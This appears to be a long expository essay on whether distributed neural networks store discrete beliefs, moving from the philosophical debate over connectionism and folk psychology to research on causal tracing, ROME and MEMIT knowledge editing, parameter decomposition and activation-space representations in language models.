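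This concession implies that the network premise is an empirical claim, because if it followed from overlapping weights alone, discovering a discrete code would be impossible. Ramsey and colleagues did not investigate the claim very far. They report no attempt to change the weights of Network A so that it lost one sentence and kept the rest. Researchers have since tried this with facts stored in large language models.

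Gary Cottrell, Adrian Cussins and others suggested that the belief is the hidden units' activation pattern, since each sentence produces its own pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs last for years, whereas a pattern disappears with the next input.

Egan thinks the standard in this reply is too strict. A belief in use might be a pattern, and a standing belief might be something else, such as the state of the weights. Classical theories also treat the two differently. Nobody has a stored sentence for everything they believe (that 4,017 is greater than 12, for instance), so defenders of the classical view posit stored sentences only for a core of beliefs and treat the rest as dispositions, or tendencies to respond in certain ways. According to Egan, they have not explained how a belief that is only a disposition could play a role in a mental process. So if standing beliefs are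 a problem for networks, classical theories have a version of the same problem.

Ned Block and Frank Jackson proposed that a network's standing belief that dogs have fur is its disposition to produce a certain pattern when it receives that sentence. The network has this disposition whatever its current activations are, just as a sugar cube is soluble even when there is no water nearby. Ramsey and colleagues accept that these dispositions last long enough to be standing beliefs but deny that they are discrete, because the same weights produce all of them. One therefore cannot say that the disposition identified with the belief about the train played a part in Clouseau's inference while the one for the belief about the hotel did not.

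Sharing a basis is not quite enough to show this. The same crystal structure may make a sugar cube both soluble and brittle, yet its brittleness had nothing to do with its dissolving in the tea. The difficulty arises more specifically in inference, where one belief has to help form another. Network A is a poor test of this, because it takes one sentence and returns one verdict. It never infers one belief from others, so nothing in it would correspond to Clouseau's two routes even if every sentence had its own weights.

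### Can shared weights do separate work?

In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) dispute one inference behind the network premise. They argue that several representations can share the same units and connections without all being causally active whenever one is. As a counterexample they present a network that Egan describes as very simple and distributed. Egan says that one can add or delete a single representation in it.

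Two weights are enough to see how this could happen. Suppose that two input units feed one output unit with weights 4 and 2, and the output is simply the weighted sum. The input (1, 1) gives 4 + 2 = 6, and the input (1, −1) gives 4 − 2 = 2. Treat these as two stored items. The weights can be split into two parts:

(4, 2) = (3, 3) + (1, −1)

For the input (1, 1), the part (3, 3) contributes 6 and the part (1, −1) contributes 1 − 1 = 0. For the input (1, −1), the contributions are 0 and 2. Both weights are used each time, but only one of the two stored items affects the answer. Subtracting 3 from each weight deletes the item (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1), which gives 0 for the first input and still gives 2 for the second.

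Ramsey replied to Forster and Saidel that no feature of their network is both causally discrete and truly distributed. Requiring both properties is a sensible test for any proposed counterexample. The eight weights for eggs in Network B fail it, since they are discrete only because no other trained sentence uses them. The example with two weights seems to pass, because both items are spread over the same two weights. One can separately remove a pattern of changes across the weights, which one could not identify by listing individual weights.

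However, the example depends on its inputs, (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, so the two items do not interfere. The sentences of Network A overlap heavily. Their codes vary in only six independent ways, one for each animal and one for each of three pairs of attribute digits. With sixteen sentences, that is too few for any change to the weights between the input and hidden units to alter the hidden pattern for one sentence and leave the other fifteen exactly as they were. Ramsey and colleagues are therefore right about inseparability for this part of Network A, but the reason is the codes and the number of sentences, and it would not apply to every network with shared weights.

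In *The causal and explanatory role of information stored in connectionist networks*, Haybron (2000) defends explaining a network's behaviour by selected items of the information stored in it. He argues that any problem with such explanations arises because the storage is superpositional, with the same weights storing several items, and not because it is distributed. Spreading one belief over a thousand weights would cause no problem if no other belief used them. Superposition itself seems to cause a problem only when the items interfere.

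### Causes without parts

The philosopher Andy Clark tried to show that individual beliefs can be causes without finding a separate part of the network for each one. *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich's side of their exchange, describes Clark's proposal that a belief caused an action if the agent would not have acted without it. If Clark sees a car crash and dials 999, his belief that there has been a crash counts as a cause, because he would not have dialled without it. His belief that cats have fur does not count, since he would have dialled anyway. The test works however thoroughly the two beliefs are mixed in the weights. Clark therefore rejects the network premise, but he agrees with Ramsey and colleagues that individual beliefs must be causes. He also rejects the part of the common-sense premise that requires beliefs to be discrete states, though he adds that a believer must grasp the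 concepts involved and have a conscious mental life.

Stich replies with a case in which Inspector Clouseau relied on his belief about the train and his belief about the hotel played no part. If Clouseau had lacked the belief about the train, he might well have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion. Clark's test then wrongly implies that the belief about the train was not a cause. Stich adds that such cases are common, since people often have several beliefs that would each lead to the same conclusion.

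This is a standard difficulty for theories that define causes by what would have happened otherwise. The usual repair is to hold the backup fixed, and ask what Clouseau would have concluded if he had lacked the belief about the train and the belief about the hotel had stayed idle. But to apply this to a network, one must know what it would be for the hotel belief to stay idle, and Clark had hoped to avoid distinguishing idle beliefs from active ones. Even the simple version of the test is incomplete, because many possible networks lack the belief, with different weights and perhaps different answers to other questions. A defender of Clark would have to say which one to use for the comparison. His test therefore gives good answers in easy cases like the crash, where any reasonable choice gives the same result, but much less certain ones in the cases the argument is about.

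### Do believers in the same thing share anything?

Ramsey and colleagues also support the network premise with a second argument, suggested to them by Jerry Fodor. Networks A and B both encode the proposition that dogs have fur. So would networks trained on a few more or a few fewer sentences, and each would have different weights. According to Ramsey and colleagues, these networks have no projectable feature in common that connectionist theory can describe. In everyday psychology, people who believe that dogs have fur form a natural group that we can generalise about, but in connectionist terms the corresponding networks would be a "chaotically disjunctive set".

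Smolensky answered in 1995 with an essay whose title announces its target, *On the projectable predicates of connectionist psychology*, and whose subtitle is "A case for belief". For the simplest networks, it is easy to describe something that believers share. Take a network with no hidden units that judges a sentence true if the weighted sum of its inputs, plus the bias, is above zero:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b > 0

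Here the x's are the digits of "Dogs have fur" and the w's are the weights. Every network that classifies the sentence as true satisfies this inequality. If we treat each network's weights and bias as the coordinates of a point, these networks fill one side of a flat boundary. Any mixture of two of them, such as the average of their weights, lies on the same side and also classifies the sentence as true, so the set of these networks is far from chaotic. "Cats have fur" has a different region, and a network can lie in both, so two beliefs can be distinct properties of the same set of weights.

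Hidden units complicate the comparison of weights. If two hidden units swap places along with all their connections, the network behaves exactly as before, but its weights form a different list, and the average of the two lists may behave quite differently. The shared property is also suspiciously close to the behaviour it is supposed to explain, since the inequality amounts to the condition for answering "true". To be projectable, it would have to support further predictions, for example about what the network learns next or how it responds to related sentences. Similarities in activation patterns across networks are another candidate for a projectable property. Ramsey later moved some way towards Forster and Saidel on projectability and revised his account, so the argument from projectability supports the network premise less securely than the argument from overlapping weights.

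### Does the ordinary idea of belief require separate parts?

Other critics accept Ramsey and colleagues' description of the networks but attack the common-sense premise. Martin Davies's 1991 argument, however, supports their side. He argued that the ordinary idea of a thinker makes demands on inner organisation even if we consider concepts rather than whole beliefs. As Egan explains his reasoning, someone who understands "bachelor" can infer from Oscar's being a bachelor that he is unmarried, and can do the same for Elmer. Both inferences display a single capacity, mastery of the concept, and Davies concludes that a single inner mechanism is responsible for both.

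Davies calls a process causally systematic, relative to a pattern in its inputs and outputs, if a common mechanism explains every transition that fits the pattern. A machine with separate entries for Oscar and Elmer could give the same correct answers as one that applies a single rule about bachelors, but only the second would have a common mechanism. So a person's tacit knowledge of such a rule is a matter of causal structure, and a network without that structure would not count as a thinker however well it performed. He thought that distributed networks typically lack it, because no single state is at work in every inference with a given concept.

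Egan rejects both this demand and the common-sense premise because, on her "minimalist" account, people take beliefs to be inner causes but have no views about how those causes are built. She argues that children can explain people by their beliefs and desires by the age of six or seven, and that nothing suggests they have opinions about functionally discrete structures by then. Research on how adults explain behaviour also shows that they treat beliefs as causes, but offers no evidence that they share views about the mechanism. Her account still allows that people could be wrong about beliefs. If Martian scientists moved a robot's limbs by remote control, the robot would have no beliefs of its own, however well it imitated a person.

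She adds an argument from genetics. A geneticist can truly say that a certain gene causes sickle-cell disease, even if the complex chemical structure that makes up the gene has no special place in the laws of biochemistry. Likewise, beliefs could be real and discrete in everyday psychology even though connectionist theory does not treat whatever realises them as a unit. This is a good reply to the demand that beliefs form a natural kind in the lower-level theory. It is less effective against superposition, because the sickle-cell gene does not consist of the same molecules as every other gene, and a person can have it or lack it while the other genes stay the same.

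The evidence from children is open to a similar doubt. Someone who has never thought about wiring may still assume that a car's radio can fail while its headlights work, and would be wrong about a car in which this could not happen. Similarly, a child who says that Alice went to the office to read her e-mail and not to see her assistant has no opinion about mechanisms, but the statement is true only if something in Alice makes it true. Egan shows that people hold no theory of discrete parts. It is a further question whether what they say could be true without such parts, and the Clouseau example is still the hard case for anyone who thinks it could.

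Egan gives up the claim that beliefs are functionally discrete but still treats them as causes, whereas Scott Sehon gives up both claims. He agrees with Ramsey and colleagues that if certain networks are the right models, beliefs are not functionally discrete causes. But he argues that nothing in everyday practice commits people to the falsity of such models. He concludes that everyday practice does not treat beliefs as functionally discrete causes, and infers that explaining an action by a belief is not a causal explanation. Egan had argued against views of this sort that "because" seems to work the same way in "she quit smoking because she believed it was affecting her health" as in "the fire started because the electrical system was overloaded".

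In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of Clark's book *Associative Engines*, Stich (1994) reports that Clark also came to doubt that beliefs need to be causes in any straightforward way. Clark answered Davies that having a concept means having a complex set of skills, which need not draw on any one mechanism. He also borrowed Dennett's view that something is a believer, whatever is inside it, if one can reliably and extensively predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. To exclude remote-controlled bodies and giant look-up tables, he added that a believer must be able to judge that it has misapplied a concept before, and must sometimes have conscious experiences that involve the concept. Stich doubts that his cat could make such a judgement, though several members of his family would insist that the cat has beliefs.

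Stich's more general complaint is that philosophers on all sides, himself included, had been announcing what ordinary people think about belief without asking them. Psychologists had found that people's assumptions about moving objects are surprising and not available to introspection, and Stich saw no reason why their assumptions about minds should be easier to discover that way. This counts equally against confident use and confident denial of the common-sense premise. Egan's appeal to studies of children and adults is at least a step towards the kind of evidence Stich wanted.

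### From mistaken ideas to no beliefs at all

If both premises are true, people are wrong about something, but perhaps only about what beliefs are like. Astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about the planets, but the planets they spoke of did exist. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that there is no general account of how to distinguish such cases from that of phlogiston, which turned out not to exist, and that the decision would be a judgement call. They judged that the states of a distributed network are too unlike beliefs to be beliefs.

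Stich soon lost confidence in this step. As he explains in *Do True Believers Exist?*, it depends on a theory of what the word "belief" refers to. If a word refers only to things that fit nearly everything people say about them, then a few mistakes about beliefs are enough to show that beliefs do not exist, but by that standard almost nothing in current science exists either. William Lycan favoured a looser theory, on which "belief" refers to whatever inner state people have been dimly pointing at, even if they are wrong about most of its properties. On that theory it is hard to see how anything could turn out not to exist, and one might as well say that phlogiston was oxygen. In the 1990 paper, Stich and his colleagues had hoped for a correct theory between these two. He now thought that there is none for cases like this one, and that the claim that beliefs do not exist is very likely neither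 true nor false. By 1994 he also doubted that the existence of beliefs depends on what ordinary people think about them, and he referred readers to *Do Connectionist Minds Have Beliefs?*, his and Warfield's reply to Clark and Smolensky.

None of this affects the network premise, because whether a trained network has states that one can add, remove or use one at a time does not depend on what "belief" refers to. An experimenter can look for such states without deciding whether to call them beliefs.

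## Can one stored fact be found in a trained network and changed alone?

One way to test whether a network stores facts separately is to try to change one fact alone. Researchers have done this since about 2020 with language models, networks that learn to predict the next word. Given "The Space Needle is located in the city of", such a model assigns a high probability to "Seattle". If someone could find what in the weights produces this answer and change it without changing any other answer, the fact would be functionally discrete, as the ordinary idea of belief seems to require. So far researchers have had more success giving a new fact a separate place in the weights than finding one that an old fact already had.

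### Tracing an answer to a layer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an activation pattern for every token at every layer. Each layer adds the outputs of two modules to the pattern from the layer before. The attention module brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward module, a small network with one layer of hidden units, processes each token's pattern separately. The last token's pattern in the final layer determines the prediction of the next token.

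*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing to find the patterns on which a factual answer depends. The experimenter runs the model three times, first normally, recording all the patterns. The second run adds random noise to the input patterns for "The Space Needle", which usually spoils the answer. The third repeats the noisy run but restores a single pattern to its value from the first. The more this raises the probability of "Seattle", the more the answer depends on that pattern.

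Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights and biases. On average, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one pattern in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. At that token, feed-forward outputs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention outputs for only 1.6. They inferred that feed-forward modules in the middle layers supply properties of a subject when they process its name, and that attention later copies those properties to the end of the sentence.

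Causal tracing shows where information about Seattle is present in the model's active states while it processes this sentence. It does not show which weights store the fact the rest of the time, so Meng and colleagues investigated the weights by changing them.

### Rewriting one association

Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, treats the second weight matrix W of a feed-forward module as a memory for pairs. The activations of the module's hidden units form a key k, which identifies the subject. The output Wk is the value stored under that key. To store a new value v\* under the key k\*, ROME solves for the matrix that returns v\* for k\* and otherwise fits the old pairs as closely as possible:

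W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys from a sample of Wikipedia text. The added matrix is rank-one, meaning that it is a column multiplied by a row.

The formula applies to the earlier example with two weights, where W = (4, 2) and the keys are (1, 1) and (1, −1). C is then twice the identity matrix, so C⁻¹k\* for the first key is (½, ½). Changing that key's value from 6 to 0 gives Λ = −6 and adds (−3, −3) to the weights. The new weights are (1, −1), which still return 2 for the second key.

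The edit changes the value for another key k by Λ times (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk. This factor can be zero for all the other stored keys only if k\* is not a weighted sum of them. If a layer stores more subjects than it has hidden units, some keys must be weighted sums of the others, and editing the value for one of those keys will change the value for at least one other key. The same problem arose with the sixteen sentences of Network A.

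ROME computes k\* by averaging the module's hidden activations over a set of texts that end with the subject's name. It then searches for a v\* that makes the model predict the new answer. A second term in the search keeps the model's continuations of "The Space Needle is a" close to the original ones. This term protects the subject's other properties, which are at risk because the key identifies only the subject, so a single value has to supply everything the module contributes about the Space Needle. On this account of storage, the value stored under a key is a bundle of properties, and the edit replaces it with a bundle that differs in one property.

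In one example, Meng and colleagues edited a model to insert the false claim that Pierre Curie's field was medicine. The edited model wrote that Curie had worked with a fellow physician, Joseph Lister, and had invented the first vaccine. The model wrongly called another physicist, Robert Millikan, an astronomer both before and after the edit.

They tested 7,500 such false facts on GPT-2 XL. After the edit, the model preferred the new answer to the old one almost every time, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded. They also asked about neighbouring subjects, for which the old answer was correct. The model preferred the correct answer for 75.4% of these, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the new statement, produced the new answer just as reliably, but left only 40.4% of the neighbouring answers correct.

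ROME edits associations in one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so altering both takes two edits. Most people would take these sentences to express one belief, but the network stores them separately. Even if the associations are discrete, they don't correspond one to one with beliefs.

### Why a successful edit does not show where the fact was

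Meng and colleagues found that edits generalised best in roughly the layers where causal tracing had shown the strongest effects, and took this to confirm that they had found where facts are stored. Both results were averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared them fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, answered correctly. Many of these facts traced to layers outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit, but the edits still worked. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

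One weakness of the comparison is that ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

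They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle feed-forward module could store any fact. If so, an edit in one layer can override information from another layer, and the original association may remain in the weights.

A simpler example is the classical program that judges the animal sentences by counting 1s. A programmer could add one line that makes it answer "false" to "Dogs have fur" and leaves its other answers unchanged. That line would store the exception in one place, although no separate part of the program stored the original answer.

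A fact that ROME inserts into a language model is also separable, because anyone who has kept a copy of the matrix ROME added can subtract it and recover the old weights exactly. According to *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), the rank-one form of the change may help an investigator without a copy identify the edited layer. Training, by contrast, builds up a fact through many small changes that overlap with those for other facts.

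The edits show that the weights of the unedited network allowed one fact to be changed almost independently of the others, which the input weights of Network A did not allow. Whether training makes any facts discrete is a separate question.

### What else an edit changes

An edit can change too little. Someone who came to believe that the Space Needle is in Paris would also expect to find it in France. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a test for whether edits carry over to such related facts, and reported that prominent editing methods often fail to change them consistently. The answer can therefore change without its consequences, which supports discreteness but makes the stored item less like a belief, since Henry's beliefs about the phone disappeared together.

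An edit can also change answers it should leave alone. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) traces these side effects mainly to correlations between the model's internal representations. This is expected from ROME's formula, in which an edit disturbs another subject to the extent that the two subjects' keys overlap after C⁻¹ corrects for common directions.

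Sometimes a single edit ruins the whole model. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reproduces a known case in which the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. The denominator in the formula for Λ and the size of the weight change were both outside their usual range by a factor of a thousand. A number in the editing formula causes this failure, so it tells us little about how the model had stored the fact.

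Long series of edits do more general harm. MEMIT spreads each change over several layers, and *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes it as effective for up to 10,000 facts. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad, without costing it accuracy* (2026) reports much less encouraging results for five combinations of model and method after 1,000 successive edits. Three scored between 0.21 and 0.28 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 0.25. After MEMIT edits, the model Mistral scored no better than guessing, while Qwen still scored 0.605. The measured success of the edits remained perfect throughout, and the scores for neighbouring subjects looked normal.

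This last detail also weakens the evidence from 2022. If a model that scores at chance on MMLU still gets normal scores for neighbouring subjects, those scores don't reliably show that everything else stayed the same.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer a geometric explanation of the damage. Activation patterns vary far more in some directions than in others. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the spread in the widest direction is about 128 million times that in the narrowest. Suppose an edit shifts a pattern by c in some direction. Relative to the usual size of the signal in that direction, the shift is

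R = √n |c| / σ

where n is the number of sample inputs and σ is the singular value, which measures the total spread of the samples in that direction. A shift that is negligible in a wide direction may therefore overwhelm the normal signal in a narrow one. Ren and colleagues found that a single edit often does this in many directions at once. They do not assume that the narrow directions carry anything important, so the geometry alone only shows that the patterns are fragile. The evidence of harm comes from their tests, in which methods that change the weights consistently damaged the models' core abilities. A simple alternative, which leaves the weights alone and looks up new facts in an external store, did better in every condition.

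These results are clearer evidence against the editing methods than against discreteness. A faulty program meant to erase one sentence from a classical computer's memory can corrupt half of that memory, even though the sentences are stored as separate items. However, the results do mean that current edits can't be used as proof that facts can be added or removed one at a time without affecting anything else.

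Removing a fact calls for even stricter tests than replacing it, because an edit may suppress certain words while leaving the memory recoverable. For memorised texts, the protocol in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) checks whether a removal disrupts other contexts in which the same words are the right continuation. It also applies 100 removals in a row to a model called OLMo-7B and then tries to recover the texts.

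### Dividing the weights before choosing a fact

Unlike editing, which starts from a fact the experimenter has chosen, parameter decomposition starts from the trained weights and tries to divide them into the parts the network itself uses. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the knowledge that the sky is blue. This knowledge might involve neurons scattered over several layers and yet correspond to a single vector in parameter space, which has one dimension for every weight. Changing the weights along that vector would change the output on inputs where the model uses the knowledge, while removing the vector would leave the output on all other inputs the same.

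This is a good definition of a discrete stored fact. It allows parts to share weights, as in the two-weight example, but requires the part to exist before anyone edits the network. To count as the fact that the sky is blue, rather than just the cause of one sentence, the part would also have to affect rewordings of that sentence and inferences that depend on the fact.

Braun and colleagues introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which trains a set of components to add up to a network's original weights. It also aims to use as few components as possible for each input and to make each component as simple as possible, meaning that it spans few layers and few directions in activation space. For each input, APD estimates how much each component affects the output, runs the network with only the most influential ones, and adjusts them so that the output matches the original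 network's.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on three small networks whose true components they knew. In the first, the network from *Toy Models of Superposition*, APD found one component per feature, consisting of that feature's column of the weight matrix with zeros elsewhere. This case is fairly easy because each entry of the matrix already belongs to a single feature. The second network is harder because it computes more functions than it has hidden units, and the third spreads such functions over several layers. APD recovered the components of all three with small errors.

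APD needs a great deal of memory, because each component is as large as the whole network. The experimenter must also guess in advance how many components an input uses. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, avoid both problems by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and training small auxiliary networks to estimate each piece's importance g for a given input, from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies each piece by

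m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays as it is, while a piece with g = 0 may shrink by any amount or vanish. The method penalises changes in the network's output, and it also penalises high values of g. A piece can therefore get a low importance only if the network can do without it whatever happens to the other unimportant pieces. The method recovered the components of APD's test networks and of two more difficult ones.

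The dispute between Clark and Stich lacked a precise sense of what it means for a stored item to be idle on some occasion, and this definition of importance provides one. But it does not settle their hardest case. If Clouseau's beliefs about the train and the hotel were two components, either of which would lead him to his conclusion, we could satisfy the definition by counting either one as important and the other as idle, so the definition alone cannot determine which belief he used.

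### How far decomposition has scaled

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter version, called VPD, to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD removes unimportant pieces at random, but it also searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage and trains the pieces to withstand it. It divided the model's 24 weight matrices (not counting those that translate between words and patterns) into about 10,000 pieces that were actually used. On average, 205 of them mattered for any one token.

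The pieces are only partly independent. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces with an importance above zero, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. They also searched for damaging removals among the supposedly unimportant pieces. The removals found by a short search changed the predictions moderately, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.83, where 0 means no change. Those found by a search sixteen times as long produced a divergence of 40. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches is too much to expect, since a search can exploit random interference among parts that play almost no role, but they consider the present resistance too low.

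They tried one edit by hand. Several pieces in the third of the model's four layers respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". By changing what one of these pieces contributes, they made the model complete emoticons with "o", as in a surprised face. Unlike with ROME, they found the part before they changed it. But they call the example cherry-picked, and a standard training method made the same change with fewer side effects when given 947 examples to learn from.

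Larger models are harder to decompose. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) compared VPD with their own method, ASPD, which ties each weight component to a feature in the model's activations. They gave a language model five texts, four on which one component was active and one on which a different component was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. For components from a single matrix of Qwen-3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, the judging model was right 57% of the time with ASPD and 22% with VPD, compared with 20% for guessing.

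Removing ASPD's components from this matrix was also more precise than removing random ones. The ratio of change in the target feature to change in other features was 6.7 times as large as with random components, but it was still only 0.053. VPD trains its components to be independently removable. ASPD leaves out that training, which often made the components worse. It therefore handles larger models partly by dropping the requirement closest to functional discreteness.

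Cao and colleagues point out that there are generally many ways to decompose a weight matrix. For example, the weights (4, 2) equal (3, 3) + (1, −1), but also (4, 0) + (0, 2). If the network only receives the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), the first decomposition is better because each input uses just one part. For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the second is better for the same reason. So which items the weights store depends on both the weights and the activation patterns on which the network uses them.

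The components that these two groups examine in detail have fairly general functions. Some help to close brackets or choose pronouns, and others respond to repeated names or to news organisations such as NBC and Fox. They are separable parts of a kind that Ramsey and colleagues did not find in their small network, but none is a candidate for the belief that the sky is blue.

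## Can the parts be directions or regions of activation space?

Single units and single weights have not proved reliable candidates for a network's parts, and since the 1980s many researchers have looked at the geometry of activation space instead. A part could be a region where the patterns for similar inputs lie close together, a direction in which the pattern shifts when a certain property is present, or a subspace spanned by several directions, such as a plane. All of these belong to the network's active state, so they are candidates for carrying what it represents while it processes an input. They do not by themselves answer the question about standing beliefs.

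### Clusters in NETtalk

An early search of this kind used NETtalk, a network that converts English spelling into speech sounds. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, gave it a window of seven letters, with 29 input units for each position. The network has to produce the phoneme, or elementary speech sound, of the middle letter. It needs the neighbouring letters because the same letter can sound different in different words, as "a" does in "gave" and "have". The network has 80 hidden units. Of its 26 output units, 21 stand for features of articulation, such as voicing or vowel height, and the other five for stress and syllable boundaries.

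Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained the network on 1,000 common words until it got 95% of the phonemes right. About a fifth of the hidden units were highly active for any given input. One unit responded only to vowels, but most contributed to several regularities, so they analyzed the pattern across all the hidden units. For each of the 79 letter-to-sound correspondences in the training words, such as "c" pronounced as "k", they averaged the hidden patterns it produced. This gave them 79 points in an 80-dimensional space. A clustering procedure then joined the two closest points into a group, and kept joining the closest groups until only one was left.

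The resulting tree completely separated vowels from consonants. Below that split, the vowels were grouped mostly by letter and the consonants more by similarity of sound. Sejnowski and Rosenberg found the same hierarchies, apart from some details, in three networks that had started from different random weights and ended up with completely different weights, even though they could not find units with the same function in different networks.

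Andy Clark used this result to argue against Ramsey and colleagues, who claimed that networks with different weights share nothing that connectionist theory could generalise about. The three cluster analyses are nearly the same, so the networks are alike at a level of description above units and weights.

It is less clear how much of this structure the network discovered. The clustering procedure returns a tree for any set of points, even random ones, so the existence of groups is not evidence that the network discovered them. The groups also match a known distinction and recur across networks, which is more informative. But the trainers had partly supplied this distinction through the output code, which has units for vowel height that almost no consonants use.

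In a second analysis, *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, Rosenberg (1987) removed that help by training a version with one output unit per phoneme, so the targets carried no information about articulation. He averaged the hidden patterns for 48 phonemes and again found that vowels separated from consonants, with two exceptions. But the finer divisions were nearly the reverse of those in the first study, with vowels now grouped by tongue position and consonants by their typical letter. The two studies used different output codes, training words and distance measures, and averaged over different things, so one can't tell which of these differences caused the reversal.

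Rosenberg then found that, in the dictionary itself, similar vowels have similar spellings. The vowels in "bit" and "beat", for example, are both often spelt with "e" or "i". From spelling frequencies alone he could predict where in the mouth speakers produce each of ten vowels almost as well as from the hidden patterns (correlations of 0.95 and 0.96). The spellings predicted vowel height less well (0.79 against 0.96). He suggested that this property requires information from several letters, but with only ten vowels the difference is weak evidence. Much of the structure in the hidden layer was therefore already in the data. The network still has that structure, but a neat set of clusters does not show that the network relies on them.

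### Shea's argument that clusters are vehicles

In *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, Shea (2007) claims that clusters in a network's activation space represent things. Modellers had already used cluster analysis to understand their networks, but without making this claim. Shea had developed it in his doctoral thesis, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), where he objects to the assumption that each hidden unit has a content and that a pattern's content is a mixture of the units' contents. He points out that this assumption leads to long disjunctive contents, which differ between networks even when they do the same task.

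Shea begins with the requirements that the vehicles would have to meet. In Townsend's (2023) summary, the vehicles must capture how the network performs its task and abstract away from particular weights and patterns. Different networks must be able to share them, and they must help explain how a network gives correct answers to inputs outside its training set.

His argument depends mainly on the last requirement. A new input produces a pattern in the input layer that the network has never received. Yet the hidden pattern often falls into a cluster that formed during training, and the later layers then treat the new input like the training inputs in that cluster. This tends to give the right answer, which is unlikely to be luck. Shea's explanation is that the new input shares a task-relevant property with those training inputs, and that the cluster tracks this property. On his account, the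 cluster represents the current input as having the property. In NETtalk, activity in the vowel cluster would mean roughly that the current letter stands for a vowel.

On this account a cluster can also misrepresent. If a new input lands in the vowel cluster but the letter stands for a consonant, the hidden layer has represented it wrongly, and the output will usually be wrong too. Shea also discusses a network meant to detect camouflaged tanks in photographs. The photographs with tanks had all been taken in the morning and those without in the afternoon, so the network learned to respond to the light and failed on new pictures. A natural explanation of this failure is that the network tracked the wrong property, and Shea thinks successes call for the same kind of explanation.

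The argument gives a good reason to describe some networks by their clusters. Shea accepts that it does not apply to networks that have no clusters or fail to generalise. Townsend notes that it also does not explain what gives a cluster its content, although we can use it to decide which content to ascribe.

His reason for choosing clusters over other groupings is less secure. In the thesis he argues that patterns close together get similar treatment from the next layer, and that closeness is the only way to ensure this. An example that Townsend takes from work by Azhar in 2016 shows the difficulty. Two hidden units with activations h₁ and h₂ feed an output unit, which receives

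2h₁ + 3h₂ + 0.3

The network puts the input in one class if this sum is positive and in the other if it is negative. The patterns (0.1, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.3) are far apart, but both give 2.6, so the output unit can't distinguish them. The patterns (−0.1, −0.02) and (−0.1, −0.05) are very close, but they give 0.04 and −0.05, so the network puts their inputs in different classes. The sum depends only on how far the pattern lies along the direction (2, 3), so moving the pattern at right angles to that direction doesn't change the output.

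Azhar concluded that the vehicles are the regions on either side of such boundaries. A region's content is the class of inputs with which it shares the most information, in the statistical sense, even if a few inputs of another class also fall into it. These regions fit the causal role of the hidden pattern better than clusters do. But because the network's final answers determine the boundaries, the regions are poorly suited to intermediate distinctions. In Rosenberg's network, there would be a region for each phoneme but none for vowels in general.

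### From regions to directions

A third option is to treat the directions themselves as the vehicles. Elman made early use of directions in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*. He trained a recurrent network, which receives its own previous hidden pattern along with each new word, on a prediction task using sentences with several embedded clauses. He then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of patterns varies most, and reported that the hidden patterns encoded grammatical relations.

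Researchers who study language models now call the general idea the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that an activation pattern h is approximately a weighted sum of fixed directions:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each dᵢ is a vector of length 1 that corresponds to one feature, such as "this text is in French". fᵢ is the strength of that feature on the current input, and b is a constant. Usually only a few strengths are above zero. Because of superposition, n can be much larger than the number of units.

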